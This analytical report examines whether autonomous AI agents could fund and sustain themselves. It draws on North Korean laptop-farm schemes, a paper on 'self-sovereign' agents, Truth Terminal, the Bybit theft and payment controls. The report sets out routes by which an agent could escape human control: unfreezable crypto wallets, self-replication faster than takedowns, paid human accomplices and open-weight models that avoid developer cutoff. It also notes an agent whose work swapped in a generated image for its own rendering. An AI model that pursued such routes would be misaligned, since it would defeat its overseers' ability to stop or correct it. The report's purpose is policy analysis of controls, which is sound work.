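Prosecuting the accomplices may hinder these workers more than any of the five payment controls. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* lists eight sentencings of laptop-farm hosts in five months. The FBI says the workers have responded by using more homes with fewer laptops in each. A single raid then does less damage, but the workers have to recruit and pay more people, any of whom might talk to the police.

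### Who found the schemes

In its announcements of the Chapman and Wang cases, the Justice Department did not explain how investigators first learned of the schemes. Both schemes ended with searches of the laptop farms, about three years after the Chapman scheme began and at least three years after the Wang scheme did. A grand jury in Ohio has charged 14 people in a third scheme, which allegedly ran from 2019 to about July 2025 and earned about $3 million from more than 70 companies, according to Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026). Those charges remain unproven.

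The best-documented discovery is a network in Texas, where the FBI searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in September 2026. *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream* (Volz) reports that the FBI worked with CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to identify the network. CrowdStrike told Volz that it had found an average of two new laptop-farm cases a day that month, which was probably a small part of the total. An FBI official quoted by the Justice Department (2026) described cooperation with private companies as central to the operation.

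Neither the Chapman nor the Wang announcement credits a bank. This is only weak evidence that payment monitoring played no part, because suspicious-activity reports are confidential and one could have prompted an investigation. Tax bills may also have drawn attention to the Chapman scheme. It left more than 70 Americans with false tax liabilities, and people billed for tax on wages they never earned have good reason to complain.

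All these figures come from schemes that investigators eventually found. Schemes that were better hidden may have lasted longer and lost even less, so the recovery rates could easily overstate the average worker's losses.

### How well the comparison fits an AI agent

Applying these cases to autonomous AI agents is an inference, because the Justice Department and the FBI do not compare the workers with agents. One reason to make the comparison is that an agent, wherever its servers are, has the same problems that laptop farms solve for the workers. Help Net Security quotes CrowdStrike as saying that these problems are "physical, financial, and legal" and that the workers cannot easily overcome them from abroad.

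An agent also has no body, but if it had money it could try to hire people to stand in for it, as the North Korean workers did. They paid Americans to attend interviews and take medical tests for them, because they needed someone who was in the right country and had the right papers. An agent would probably depend on such people more heavily, since a North Korean worker can at least join a video call as a human. AI is already narrowing that gap. Volz reports that the workers use it to create résumés and photos and to get through online interviews.

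An AI agent would find the backing of a state harder to replace. North Korea assigns thousands of people to this work, and its officials receive the money. According to the FBI, the government takes an estimated 85–90% of the revenue. The workers have also threatened violence to keep Americans from quitting. Chapman received wages in her own accounts and could have kept them, so anyone who relies on such an accomplice needs some hold over that person. An agent could offer little beyond future fees.

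An agent's finances would be simpler in one respect, because it mainly needs to pay for servers, while the workers have to get their wages past sanctions and back to Pyongyang. An accomplice could pay for the servers with an ordinary card, and the money would never have to leave the US banking system.

The need for identities would limit how much an agent gains from speed and numbers. An agent that can do the work could hold many jobs at once by running a copy for each, but every job also requires an identity, which someone has to steal or buy. The Wang scheme used more than 80 identities to reach just over 100 employers. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold stolen American identities to North Korean workers, got five years in prison and agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme That Generated Income*.

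The need for accomplices limits growth in the same way. Chapman's scheme earned about $5.7 million a year through the one host prosecutors identified, while the Wangs' team of six brought in $200,000 to $300,000 a year per person. To earn $100 million a year in wages, a group of agents would need about 18 accomplices as productive as Chapman, or several hundred as productive as the members of the Wangs' team. Running more copies of the model would not reduce that number unless each accomplice could support more jobs without attracting attention.

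The FBI reports that North Korean workers increasingly win jobs at Western companies and then pay freelancers, usually in South Asia or West Africa, a fraction of the salary to do the work. Their place on an American payroll earns them the difference. An AI agent could do the freelancers' work, but it would still need a place on the payroll to collect the salary.

An AI agent has a lawful option that the North Koreans lack. Sanctions make it illegal to buy the North Koreans' work, whoever arranges it. But if the client allows it, a person can openly take on a contract, use an AI agent to do the work and be paid in their own name. This sponsor has no need to deceive the bank, but the client owes the money to the sponsor, not to the agent.

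## The self-funding agent: a crypto wallet and the break-even condition

A sponsor who takes on contracts for an agent also collects the money. If clients paid in crypto, the agent could collect it directly, because a crypto wallet doesn't require a legal name. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define a self-sovereign agent as an AI system that acquires and spends the resources it needs to keep running, without continuing human participation. They acknowledge that no complete example exists but call such agents a near-term possibility, and they describe four levels leading to full self-sovereignty.

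| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks using a sponsor's accounts, money and computing power | The sponsor, by ending the program or cancelling its passwords |
| 2. Self-funded | Hold and spend its own money, and earn enough to cover its costs | The company that hosts it, however much money the agent has |
| 3. Replicating | Rent new servers and copy itself onto them | Anyone who can remove copies faster than the agent makes them |
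| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also test and install changes to its own code and strategies | No single company or authority |

Money matters most at levels 2 and 3. An agent at level 2 has to cover its own bills, and one at level 3 also has to pay for each new copy.

### What nobody can disable

A crypto network checks only that a payment has a valid signature and that the wallet holds enough to cover it, so it treats programs and people alike. Qu and colleagues write that such wallets "cannot be disabled at the protocol level". The protocol is the network's set of rules for accepting payments, and under those rules nobody can cancel a key. According to Marino and Juels, halting transactions would require control of most of the network's computers, which is hard to get.

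The claim applies to the wallet but not to every token in it. If a stablecoin's issuer freezes the agent's address, the agent's key still works, but the agent can't transfer that stablecoin. Only a token without an issuer, such as Bitcoin, avoids this.

To give the law some control over agents' money, Qu and colleagues suggest treating an agent as a limited legal person, somewhat like a company. It could be sued or fined, and might have to carry insurance or post a bond. Its obligations would attach to its funds, for example through a power to freeze or seize them, and people who enabled or profited from the agent would remain liable.

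The paper does not explain how a court would seize money from a wallet that nobody can disable. A court could order a token issuer to freeze an address, or the law could require developers to post a bond before launch. But if an anonymous person launches an agent that keeps Bitcoin under its own key, no issuer can freeze the money, and that person probably won't have posted a bond. The proposal would work best on agents whose developers obey the law, which are also the easiest to control by other means.

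### The break-even condition

An agent reaches level 2 when the revenue it can expect over some period, such as a week, at least covers its costs:

**expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries**

The condition's costs include inference (running the model), tools (outside services), cloud (servers and storage) and retries (failed attempts). Qu and colleagues define the transaction term as "fees paid for cryptocurrency transactions". The condition counts revenue in full, with no term for refunds, frozen balances, late payments or an exchange that refuses to convert the agent's tokens.

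The omission matters little if customers pay in a token that suppliers also accept and nobody freezes it. But the paper's own examples of income include freelance work and blogging, where a platform usually stands between the agent and the money. For those, the condition needs a *retained share*, the part of revenue that the agent can actually spend during the period:

**retained share × expected revenue ≥ costs**

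Qu and colleagues do not include this term. In an example with invented figures, suppose an agent attempts 100 freelance jobs a month. Clients accept 40 and pay $400 for each, so its revenue is $16,000. The agent spends $100 on inference per job, or $4,000 for the accepted jobs and $6,000 for the failures, which are counted here as retries. It also spends $1,000 on tools, $800 on cloud services and $200 on transaction fees. Its costs total $12,000, so by the original condition it makes a profit of $4,000.

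Now suppose clients pay through a platform that allows refunds and sends the agent what remains after refunds in stablecoins. Suppose also that the agent must convert some of those stablecoins to pay suppliers.

| | Money left |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $16,000 |
| After clients reclaim 10% | $14,400 |
| After a freeze on 15% of the remainder | $12,240 |
| After conversion costs 3% of the remainder | $11,873 |

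The agent ends the month $127 short of breaking even. It needed to keep 75% of its revenue but kept 74%. Without refunds or conversion costs, it would have kept 85% and made a $1,600 profit despite the freeze.

The share of revenue the agent needs to keep equals its costs divided by its revenue, so an agent with higher margins can lose a larger share and still break even. The card sales and remote wage cases give a rough idea of what share is realistic. The honest card shop whose processor closed its account in the third month had received 60% of its sales revenue by then, which would be too little for this agent. The North Korean workers in the Wang and Chapman cases kept about 84% and 97% of their wages, which would have been enough.

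A monthly average also doesn't show when payments arrive. The agent spends $400 a day, so if it starts with $10,000 and clients pay 30 days after the work, it runs out of money on day 25, about five days before the first payments would arrive. An ordinary business could borrow to cover the gap. Xu proposes letting agents borrow against a public record of their past work, but a new agent would have no such record. Qu and colleagues expect agents to keep reserves for bad periods, but these would help during a freeze only if they were held outside the frozen wallet.

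Agents can also lose money through their own mistakes. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone $100 in tokens but sent $450,000 worth. Another, AIxbt, sent about $100,000 in crypto to an attacker who had slipped it a command. The retry term covers wasted computation but not losses like these.

Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement they consider likely to appear early, in which each copy of an agent has a private wallet and pays part of its surplus into a second wallet it shares with the developer. This gives developers a reason to launch agents, but leaves each copy with less to save or spend on replication.

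### What agents can earn

For evidence on earning, Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built by the Center for AI Safety (a research non-profit) and Scale AI (a data company). They overstate what it shows when they describe it as a demonstration of agents completing freelance projects on Upwork, a platform for hiring freelancers. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects are jobs that human freelancers had already finished. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human experts judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The benchmark reports "dollars earned", but this is the price of the original human work, and no client pays the agent.

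Qu and colleagues also cite the index for the opposite point, that the best agents succeed only 2.5% of the time. That was the top score when Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, but it had risen to 15.8% by July 2026. The Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen (*Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, 2026) reports a ranking of 10 November in which Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of tasks, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%.

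A higher success rate does not guarantee a profit, because stronger models can cost more to run. The benchmark's organisers originally capped spending at $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later caps of $50 for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5. Dividing the cap by the success rate gives the most an agent would spend for each job a client accepts.

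| Agent | Cap per job | Success rate | Maximum cost per accepted job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | $30 | 2.5% | $1,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July 2026 | $50 | 8.3% | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | $150 | 15.8% | $950 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | $150 (assumed) | 41.3% | $360 |

The jobs were worth $633 on average, but the median was $200. If every run spent up to its cap, Claude Fable 5 would have lost money at the average price, despite succeeding about six times as often as Manus. Claude Fable 5.2 would make money at the average price but lose money at the median. Actual costs are probably lower, because the organisers set the later caps so that few runs would reach them. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens (fragments of words), so $150 would buy 3.75 million output tokens if none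 of it were spent on input.

So the newest agents may be able to do enough freelance work to cover their computing costs, which was implausible a year earlier. It is less clear whether they could run a freelance business, because the index excludes jobs that require direct contact with clients, and the agent does not have to find the work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole professions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

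Agents also seem to be poor judges of finished work. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety built from a frontier agent passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a rendering of its own crude 3D model. A freelancing agent that cannot recognise bad work will send it to clients, so the same weakness that keeps its success rate down would also lead to refund requests.

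An agent might do better with cheap, simple work. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned roughly $200 in a week. They also mention a model, MiniMax M2.5, with a reported running cost of about a dollar an hour. An agent that earned $200 a week and ran continuously on that model would spend about $168, so it would need to keep 84% of its income to break even. The evidence is thin, since the income figure comes from the builder's own post about a single week, and the platform that paid the money probably had an account holder on file.

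### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, the best-known agent with a fortune in crypto, earned almost none of it by selling work. It is a chatbot that its developer, Andy Ayrey, connected to an X account. In 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin, which The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin* describes as a one-time grant.

That October an anonymous user created GOAT, a *memecoin* (a token whose value rests on a joke and the attention it attracts), and sent some to Truth Terminal's wallet. The bot began to promote GOAT, buyers rushed in, and within days Blockworks put the wallet's holdings at more than $500,000. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024) reports that the bot's holdings were worth at least $1 million by 20 October.

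At first this fortune depended on one token, GOAT. Other people then sent the bot their own memecoins, hoping it would promote them, and Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* reported that another token had overtaken GOAT. Index.vn's *AI bot that posts unusual content receives $50,000 in Bitcoin* gives a total of around $40 million, with only about $1.5 million in GOAT, though it wrongly dates this to April 2024, before GOAT existed. The bot now held a wider mix of tokens, but nearly all its income still depended on its ability to draw attention to memecoins. Qu and colleagues make a similar criticism of agents with their own wallets. They say most rely on a single source of income, typically memecoins, and could lose it when a platform changes its policies.

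A wallet's paper value can also be far more than its owner could spend. The usual method multiplies the number of tokens by the latest price, but a large sale of a memecoin tends to push that price down, especially if the seller is the celebrity who made the coin popular.

People also controlled the bot's posts and money. Blockworks reported that Ayrey approved the posts before they appeared. In a statement reproduced in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, Ayrey said he managed the wallet and would not touch its tokens until a transparent system of governance was in place. The bot's sponsor had in effect frozen its money, so the tokens were not usable revenue at that time, whatever their market price. By early 2025 a foundation held the wallets. Coinlive quoted Ayrey as calling this arrangement "guardianship" or "custody".

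In Qu and colleagues' terms, Truth Terminal had enough money for level 2 but the controls of level 1. Its case shows that an AI persona can quickly attract large sums from strangers. It gives little reason to expect the same for the next thousand agents, because they would compete for the same attention without the novelty.

### Paying for models and servers in crypto

An agent that keeps its money in crypto needs suppliers that accept it. Qu and colleagues name two services that sell access to language models for crypto, OpenRouter and AI/ML API, and mention emerging cloud services that sell computing power the same way. They do not describe these companies' identity checks, so the examples show only that an agent could pay without a bank.

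A supplier can accept crypto without accepting anonymous customers. It can take stablecoins and still ask for a verified email address, a phone number or a company name. It can also accept small customers without checks and ask questions once they want many servers. The participant in the rogue-replication debate who rented servers without a KYC check did not mention paying in crypto.

Even an anonymous customer usually has an account, and the supplier can close it. Qu and colleagues identify this as the weak point of a level 2 agent. The problem is worse for agents that use the most capable models, because the top five models on the Remote Labor Index all belong to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which keep the weights private. An agent built on one of these models can buy access through a reseller, but the developer can still cut it off. To avoid this dependence, the agent would have to run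 a model with public weights on rented chips, even if it earned less that way.

Xu proposes removing the supplier's discretion as well. Chip owners would list their spare capacity on a blockchain, agents would bid for it from their own wallets, and a program would assign the machines and release the payment. Such a market could let agents rent chips without filling out an application, if enough owners of powerful chips agreed to rent to customers they could not identify.

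### Common or merely possible

Qu and colleagues argue that control by cloud companies, platforms and governments affects the "prevalence, not existence" of self-sovereign agents, because an agent can spread across providers and countries, and its wallet frees it from depending on any one sponsor. They add that an agent need not earn money all the time or in every field, so one profitable niche could be enough.

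This is hard to dispute if it means only that one such agent could exist somewhere, because no payment control catches everything and the agents need to find only one supplier that doesn't check its customers. But the paper's condition for level 3 makes it harder to separate whether such agents exist from how common they are. A population of agents lasts only if it starts new copies faster than others take them down, and the agents have to pay for those copies out of their surplus.

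Suppose 100 agents each make the $4,000 monthly profit from the earlier example, and launching a copy takes $12,000, which covers its first month. Together they can pay for about 33 new copies a month, so the population grows if hosting companies shut down 20 a month. If the agents keep only 85% of their revenue, each has $1,600 left and together they can afford only 13 copies. The population then shrinks towards zero, so a control that only reduces agents' income could eliminate them even if every agent stays above break-even.

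Qu and colleagues expect some people to launch replacements as an experiment or out of ideology. The agents would then survive because of human backers, even if nobody controlled any one of them after launch. They also warn that a small number of agents could do disproportionate harm, citing botnets, networks of hijacked computers, as a precedent. The comparison is weaker financially, because a botnet runs on machines whose owners pay for the electricity, while an agent that rents its servers has to pay for them every month.

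## The Bybit theft: frozen tokens and exchange checks on stolen crypto

Nobody can disable an agent's crypto wallet, but exchanges and other companies can still refuse its money. Those companies faced a major test on 21 February 2025, when thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, one of the world's largest crypto exchanges. Five days later, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to a North Korean operation that the FBI calls "TraderTraitor". In the alert, the FBI listed 51 addresses connected to the thieves and asked exchanges and other companies to block money coming from those addresses. Eighteen months after the theft, Bybit and its partners had recovered or frozen between 5% and 6% of the stolen money.

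The theft accounted for roughly 40% of all crypto stolen in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Tracing firms, exchanges and police therefore had strong reasons to look for the money, and they knew exactly where it had started. But the thieves had state backing and a lot of practice. Crowdfund Insider's *North Korea’s Crypto Theft Machine Shows No Signs of Slowing* cites an estimate by Elliptic, a tracing firm, that North Korean groups have stolen more than $6 billion in crypto.

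### What happened to the $1.5 billion

Most of the stolen money was ether, the native token of the Ethereum blockchain. *RiskTagger* (2025), a paper on automated tracing, gives the breakdown below, which totals about $1.4 billion at the prices the paper uses.

| Token | Amount stolen | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Ether (ETH) | 401,000 | $1,068 million |
| stETH | 90,000 | $260 million |
| cmETH | 15,000 | $43 million |
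| mETH | 8,000 | $26 million |

Ether has no issuer, but separate projects manage the other three tokens, which represent ether that its owners have committed to helping run the network. Unlock Blockchain reported that the team behind one project, mETH Protocol, recovered 15,000 cmETH, which matches the full amount of that token stolen. Nobody could do the same for the ether, which made up three quarters of the stolen value.

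Researchers identified the first addresses within 18 minutes, according to Hacken, a blockchain security company, and Unlock Blockchain put the amount frozen within a day at $42.89 million. But the thieves moved faster, laundering at least $160 million in the first 48 hours, according to an estimate in *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

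Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, published two progress reports in March 2025, which ForkLog, a crypto news site, reproduced. The last row of the table uses the totals that Bybit (2026) announced when it sued North Korea.

| Date | Frozen | Still traceable | Lost to tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2025 | 3% | 77% | 20% |
| 20 March 2025 | 3.5% | 88.9% | 7.6% |
| 8 August 2026 | 5–6%, including money recovered | No figure | No figure |

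The share of the stolen money that analysts had lost track of fell by more than half in sixteen days, presumably because they worked out where some of it had gone. That share therefore depends on what analysts know on a given day, and it can rise or fall.

In late March, analysts could trace almost 89% of the money, but companies had frozen only 3.5%. Being able to see a balance on a public blockchain doesn't let anyone move it without the key. Crowdfund Insider reports that the thieves laundered more than $1 billion, at least two thirds of what they took, within six months.

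By August 2026 Bybit had recovered about $48.4 million, and more than 28 exchanges and custodians (firms that keep crypto for others) had frozen a further $30.5 million. The $43 million in cmETH probably makes up most of the recovered sum. If so, other efforts had recovered only about $5 million. Bybit had also set up a bounty programme for people who helped trace the money, according to Gulf News' *Bybit sues North Korea and Lazarus Group over $1.5 billion crypto hack*.

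The FBI's team for bank transfers froze a much larger share, 58% of the money in its 2025 cases. But few email fraudsters have a state's resources, so this isn't a fair comparison of banks with crypto. The Bybit thieves also may not have kept all of the other 94–95%. Nobody has published what they paid to launder it or how much they were able to spend.

Even frozen money may not go back to the victim. Bybit obtained a US court order that bars unidentified holders of certain stolen assets from moving them while its lawsuit continues. A thief in Pyongyang can ignore the order, but an exchange that does business in the United States cannot easily do so. Other creditors may then compete for the stolen assets the exchange holds. *North Korea Victims Fight Crypto Co. Over $71M Frozen Funds* (Setty, 2026) reports that after a different hack, people with $696 million in court judgments against North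 Korea asked a New York court to keep $71 million in crypto frozen so they could collect it.

### How a token issuer blocks an address

A stablecoin runs on a *smart contract*, a program stored on a blockchain. The contract keeps a list of addresses and their balances. When a holder sends 100 tokens, the contract checks the signature and the balance, then subtracts 100 from one address and adds 100 to another. Contracts with a freeze function also check a list of blocked addresses. The token issuer has a special key that lets it add an address to that list without the holder's key or consent. The contract then rejects any attempt to send tokens from that address.

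The two largest token issuers, Tether and Circle, can both freeze their tokens. Circle's terms of use for its stablecoin, USDC, reserve the right to freeze tokens in "Blocked Addresses", according to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026). The paper also describes Tether's largest freeze, which blocked $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company in January 2026. *Legitimate Overrides* describes this kind of control as fast but notes that it leaves the decision to a company's discretion.

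A freeze must be fast because it stops only the tokens still in the address. After thieves robbed Poly Network, a service that moves tokens between blockchains, Tether froze $33 million of its tokens before the thieves could move them. *SoK* (2024), a survey of security failures in such services, recommends that operators establish contacts with token issuers and exchanges before an attack.

Bitcoin has no contract of this kind and no company with a special key. Its network applies the same rules to every address, so police can block bitcoin only when a firm such as an exchange holds the key for its customer. Ether works the same way. By 4 March 2025 the Bybit thieves had turned about 83% of the stolen ether into bitcoin, according to ForkLog. Stablecoin freezes could do little about this because neither token has an issuer.

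An agent with savings in bitcoin could lose as much to a fall in price as to a freeze. CSIS notes that bitcoin dropped 20% from its January 2025 high around the time of the theft. An agent that bought at the high would have lost a fifth of its savings, more than it would have lost to the 15% freeze in the earlier freelance example.

### From a traced address to a held deposit

Tracing starts from an address already linked to a crime. Bybit could see which addresses had received its money. Analysts then follow each later payment on the public ledger and label the addresses they can identify, for example as "Bybit theft" or with the name of an exchange. Some labels come from what companies and investigators know about an address's owner, and others are inferences from payment patterns. Tracing firms sell the labels to exchanges in their screening software, while the FBI published its own list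 for anyone to use.

*RiskTagger* describes an agent built on a language model that labels laundering addresses without a human analyst. Cheaper labelling would make it practical to trace crimes much smaller than the Bybit theft, though mistakes would also spread faster.

A blockchain payment doesn't need the recipient's approval, so an exchange cannot stop a deposit from reaching its address and can only decide whether to credit the customer. Typically, screening software looks up the sending address and estimates how much of the deposit comes from labelled sources. If the estimate exceeds the exchange's limit, the exchange holds the deposit and asks the customer where the money came from. If it accepts the explanation, it can release the funds. Otherwise, it can report the customer to the authorities and keep the balance frozen until they decide whether to seize it.

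In one case that Hacken describes, about $150,000 of the $1.5 billion stolen from Bybit reached an exchange, which froze it once someone had identified the source. Exchanges evidently act on even small parts of the stolen money. Unlock Blockchain reported that in June 2025 Greek authorities traced part of the money to a wallet at a Greek exchange and ordered its seizure.

But an exchange that chooses not to check where money came from can undo much of this work. About $200 million of the stolen funds passed through eXch, which made no identity checks, before German authorities closed it. That is more than six times the amount frozen at all the cooperating exchanges and custodians together. eXch had access to the labels too, so better tracing alone would not have helped.

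Authorities can try to isolate exchanges they cannot close. In November 2026, FinCEN ordered US financial institutions not to process fund transfers involving the exchange MEXC, according to Friling Law's *Weekly Regulatory Update* (2026). FinCEN attributed at least $16 billion in illicit transactions to MEXC. The order makes it harder to get dollars out of the exchange but does not prevent anyone from sending crypto to it.

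### The rules in late 2026

Exchanges in the United States and the EU already have to identify their customers. Many also fall under the *travel rule*, which requires a firm that sends money for a customer to pass on details of the sender and the recipient. The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law of July 2025, will also impose duties on token issuers, but regulators have not finished the rules that implement it.

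| Rule | Applies to | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US identity and reporting rules | Exchanges | Identify customers and report suspicious activity | In force |
| US travel rule | Firms that send money for customers | Pass on sender and recipient details | In force |
| GENIUS Act | Issuers of payment stablecoins | Be able to block, freeze and reject transactions; obey lawful orders | Takes effect on 18 January 2027 |
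| US anti-money-laundering rule for stablecoins | The same issuers | Run AML and sanctions programmes | Sent for White House approval in November 2026 |
| US customer-identification rule for stablecoins | The same issuers | Identify direct customers | Proposed in June 2026 |
| EU anti-money-laundering regulation | Crypto firms in the EU | Keep no anonymous accounts | Applies from July 2027 |

The travel rule works best when a firm handles each end of a transfer. Suppose an agent's sponsor sends $5,000 in stablecoins from an account at one exchange to a supplier's account at another. The sponsor's exchange has to tell the supplier's exchange who is paying, because in the United States the rule covers transfers of $3,000 or more. If the agent pays from a wallet whose key it holds, no firm sends the payment, so nobody has to supply a name and the supplier's exchange sees only the wallet's address.

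On 6 November 2026, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew a plan to tighten this rule. The six-year-old proposal would have applied the requirements to crypto and lowered the threshold for payments across US borders, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. Friling Law stresses that the existing duties to identify customers and report suspicious activity remain.

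The GENIUS Act requires a token issuer to be able to carry out an order from a court or federal agency to seize, freeze or "burn" (destroy) tokens, or to prevent their transfer, according to *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026) by FinCEN and OFAC, the Treasury office that runs US sanctions. Tether and Circle had already built freeze functions before the Act. An issuer that can burn tokens can also create the same number for a victim, which comes close to reversing a payment.

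That document proposes the anti-money-laundering rule in the table and distinguishes between two markets. In the *primary market*, the issuer deals with its own customer, for example by selling new tokens for dollars. In the *secondary market*, holders pay each other, and the issuer is involved only through its contract. The issuer would need the technical power to block transactions in both markets, according to the law firm Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). But Sidley, another law firm, notes that the issuer would not have to monitor secondary-market payments or report suspicious ones.

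Identity checks would have the same limit. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* that the June 2026 proposal would require issuers to identify only the customers they deal with directly, because regulators judged it unfeasible to check every holder. An agent that earns stablecoins from its clients and spends them with its suppliers might never become a direct customer. The issuer could freeze the agent's address without ever having been required to find out who was using it.

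The anti-money-laundering rules proposed in April may still change before they take effect. On 21 October 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, issued its final rule on matters such as reserves and redemption but left money laundering to the separate rule, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule*. Keely (2026), in *FDIC, Treasury Send Stablecoin Rules For White House OK*, reported on 19 November that the Treasury had sent anti-money-laundering standards for final approval.

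Exchanges will also have to be more selective about stablecoins. From 18 July 2028, crypto service providers may not deal in stablecoins that fail to comply with the GENIUS Act, according to The Legal 500's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Treasury proposed extending liability under the Act to exchanges. An agent could choose a token that nobody can freeze, but it might then have trouble finding a US exchange that would convert it.

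The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, as adopted in 2024, will restrict anonymity at exchanges more directly. From July 2027, it bars crypto firms from keeping anonymous accounts and from handling tokens designed to hide transactions. The ban doesn't cover wallets whose users hold their own keys, so an agent in Europe could still receive tokens without giving a name. To turn them into euros, it would have to find a sponsor or leave the regulated market.

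### Why freeze totals are not success rates

Comparing the amount frozen with the amount of criminal money can mislead readers about how well freezes work. Tether's largest freeze, of $182 million, equals about 1% of the $16 billion in illicit transactions that FinCEN attributed to MEXC alone. That is not the share of criminal money that token issuers catch, because the $182 million covers one freeze by one company, while the $16 billion covers an exchange that handles many tokens.

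Even a token issuer's complete total of frozen funds would not show what share of illicit money it had frozen, because a freeze applies to a balance, while estimates of illicit activity usually count payments. If a thief moves the same $1 million five times before the issuer freezes it, an estimate that counts every payment records $5 million of illicit transactions. The issuer then appears to have frozen 20% of the stolen money, when it froze all of it.

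The ratio can also make freezes look too effective, because a token issuer may still count money that it froze and later released as lawful. But the ratio can miss the effect of the threat of a freeze. Some thieves may avoid stablecoins because issuers can freeze them, which makes their money harder to store at a steady value even though none of it is frozen.

A better measure would follow a fixed set of thefts and record how much of each the thieves could still spend after, say, a year. The Bybit figures come closer to this than a total of frozen funds does, because they all refer to one known sum, but they cover only one theft by an unusually capable group.

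### Small, lawful earnings

Suppose an agent sells written reports for $50 each in stablecoins and delivers what it promises. No customer reports a crime, so tracing firms have no address to start from, and its payments look like those of many other small sellers. Bybit's pressure after losing $1.5 billion led to freezes, but this agent has no victim to press for one. The proposed US rules would not make the token issuer look for the agent either. If its suppliers take stablecoins, it could probably earn and spend them for a long time. If they don't, it would need a sponsor to pass an exchange's identity check.

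Authorities can act against money because of who earned it, even if nobody stole it. The Justice Department's case over $7.74 million in crypto rests on sanctions against North Korea, although employers had willingly paid some of it as wages. No such sanctions apply to AI agents as a group. But if a government banned agents from holding money without a sponsor, token issuers would already have the means to enforce the ban against any address they could link to an agent.

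The agent could also lose money because of its customers. Suppose it has sold 40 reports for a total of $2,000, and two customers paid with money that a tracing firm later links to a theft. The agent knew nothing about the theft, and only $100, or 5% of its balance, is suspect. When it sends the $2,000 to an exchange through its sponsor's account, the exchange might release everything, hold the $100, or hold the full deposit while it asks questions.

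The sponsor could answer with the agent's sales records and proof of identity. If a token issuer mistakenly froze the address of an agent without a sponsor, the agent could supply its sales records but could not show who owned the money or sue to recover it. Even a sponsor might give up on a small sum, because a lawyer would soon cost more than $2,000.

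## Visa, Mastercard and Stripe: payment systems built for AI agents

An agent that has earned money and kept it still needs a way to spend it, and most sellers want a card or a bank transfer. Since 2025, Visa, Mastercard and Stripe have been building systems that let an AI agent pay with its sponsor's card. These systems remove many of the obstacles at an ordinary checkout, but only for agents whose developers and sponsors have identified themselves. They could also make it easier for shops to refuse all other agents.

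### What an unverified agent meets

An agent with valid card details that tries to buy something from an online shop may still have to get past screening software, which many shops use to keep bots out. This software has traditionally judged visitors by their internet address and how their browser identifies itself. Visitors can fake both, so the software makes mistakes, as Lohe and Allen note in *Securing agentic commerce*, written for the web security company Cloudflare.

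An agent that gets into a site has to use pages designed for people. Stripe's talk *Machine payments and the protocols behind agentic commerce*, led by the engineer Steve Kaliski, describes how the agent has to guess as it picks out the right product, finds the full price with tax and fees, and fills in the payment form before a CAPTCHA stops it.

Shops have good reason to be wary of AI agents, because criminals use them to test stolen card numbers. Signifyd, which sells fraud prevention, counted 175% more AI-driven attacks of this kind in the first four months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Wagner and Mushahwar, two US lawyers who advise companies on payments, cite this figure and warn that a customer's shopping agent and a criminal's agent can look very similar at checkout, and that a shop that blocks everything automated loses real sales.

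If the agent submits the form, the card's issuer scores the payment for signs of fraud before deciding whether to approve it. Chargebacks911, which sells dispute services, claims that fraud-scoring systems learned from human signals such as purchase patterns and device history, and that agents' methodical behaviour disrupts them, according to The Paypers. The company profits from concern about this problem, but the claim is plausible, because a purchase made in four seconds from a data centre looks odd on a card whose owner usually shops from a phone.

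The issuer may also ask the cardholder to authenticate the payment. An agent with a sponsor can wait for the sponsor to respond. If the cardholder doesn't authenticate the payment, the purchase normally fails.

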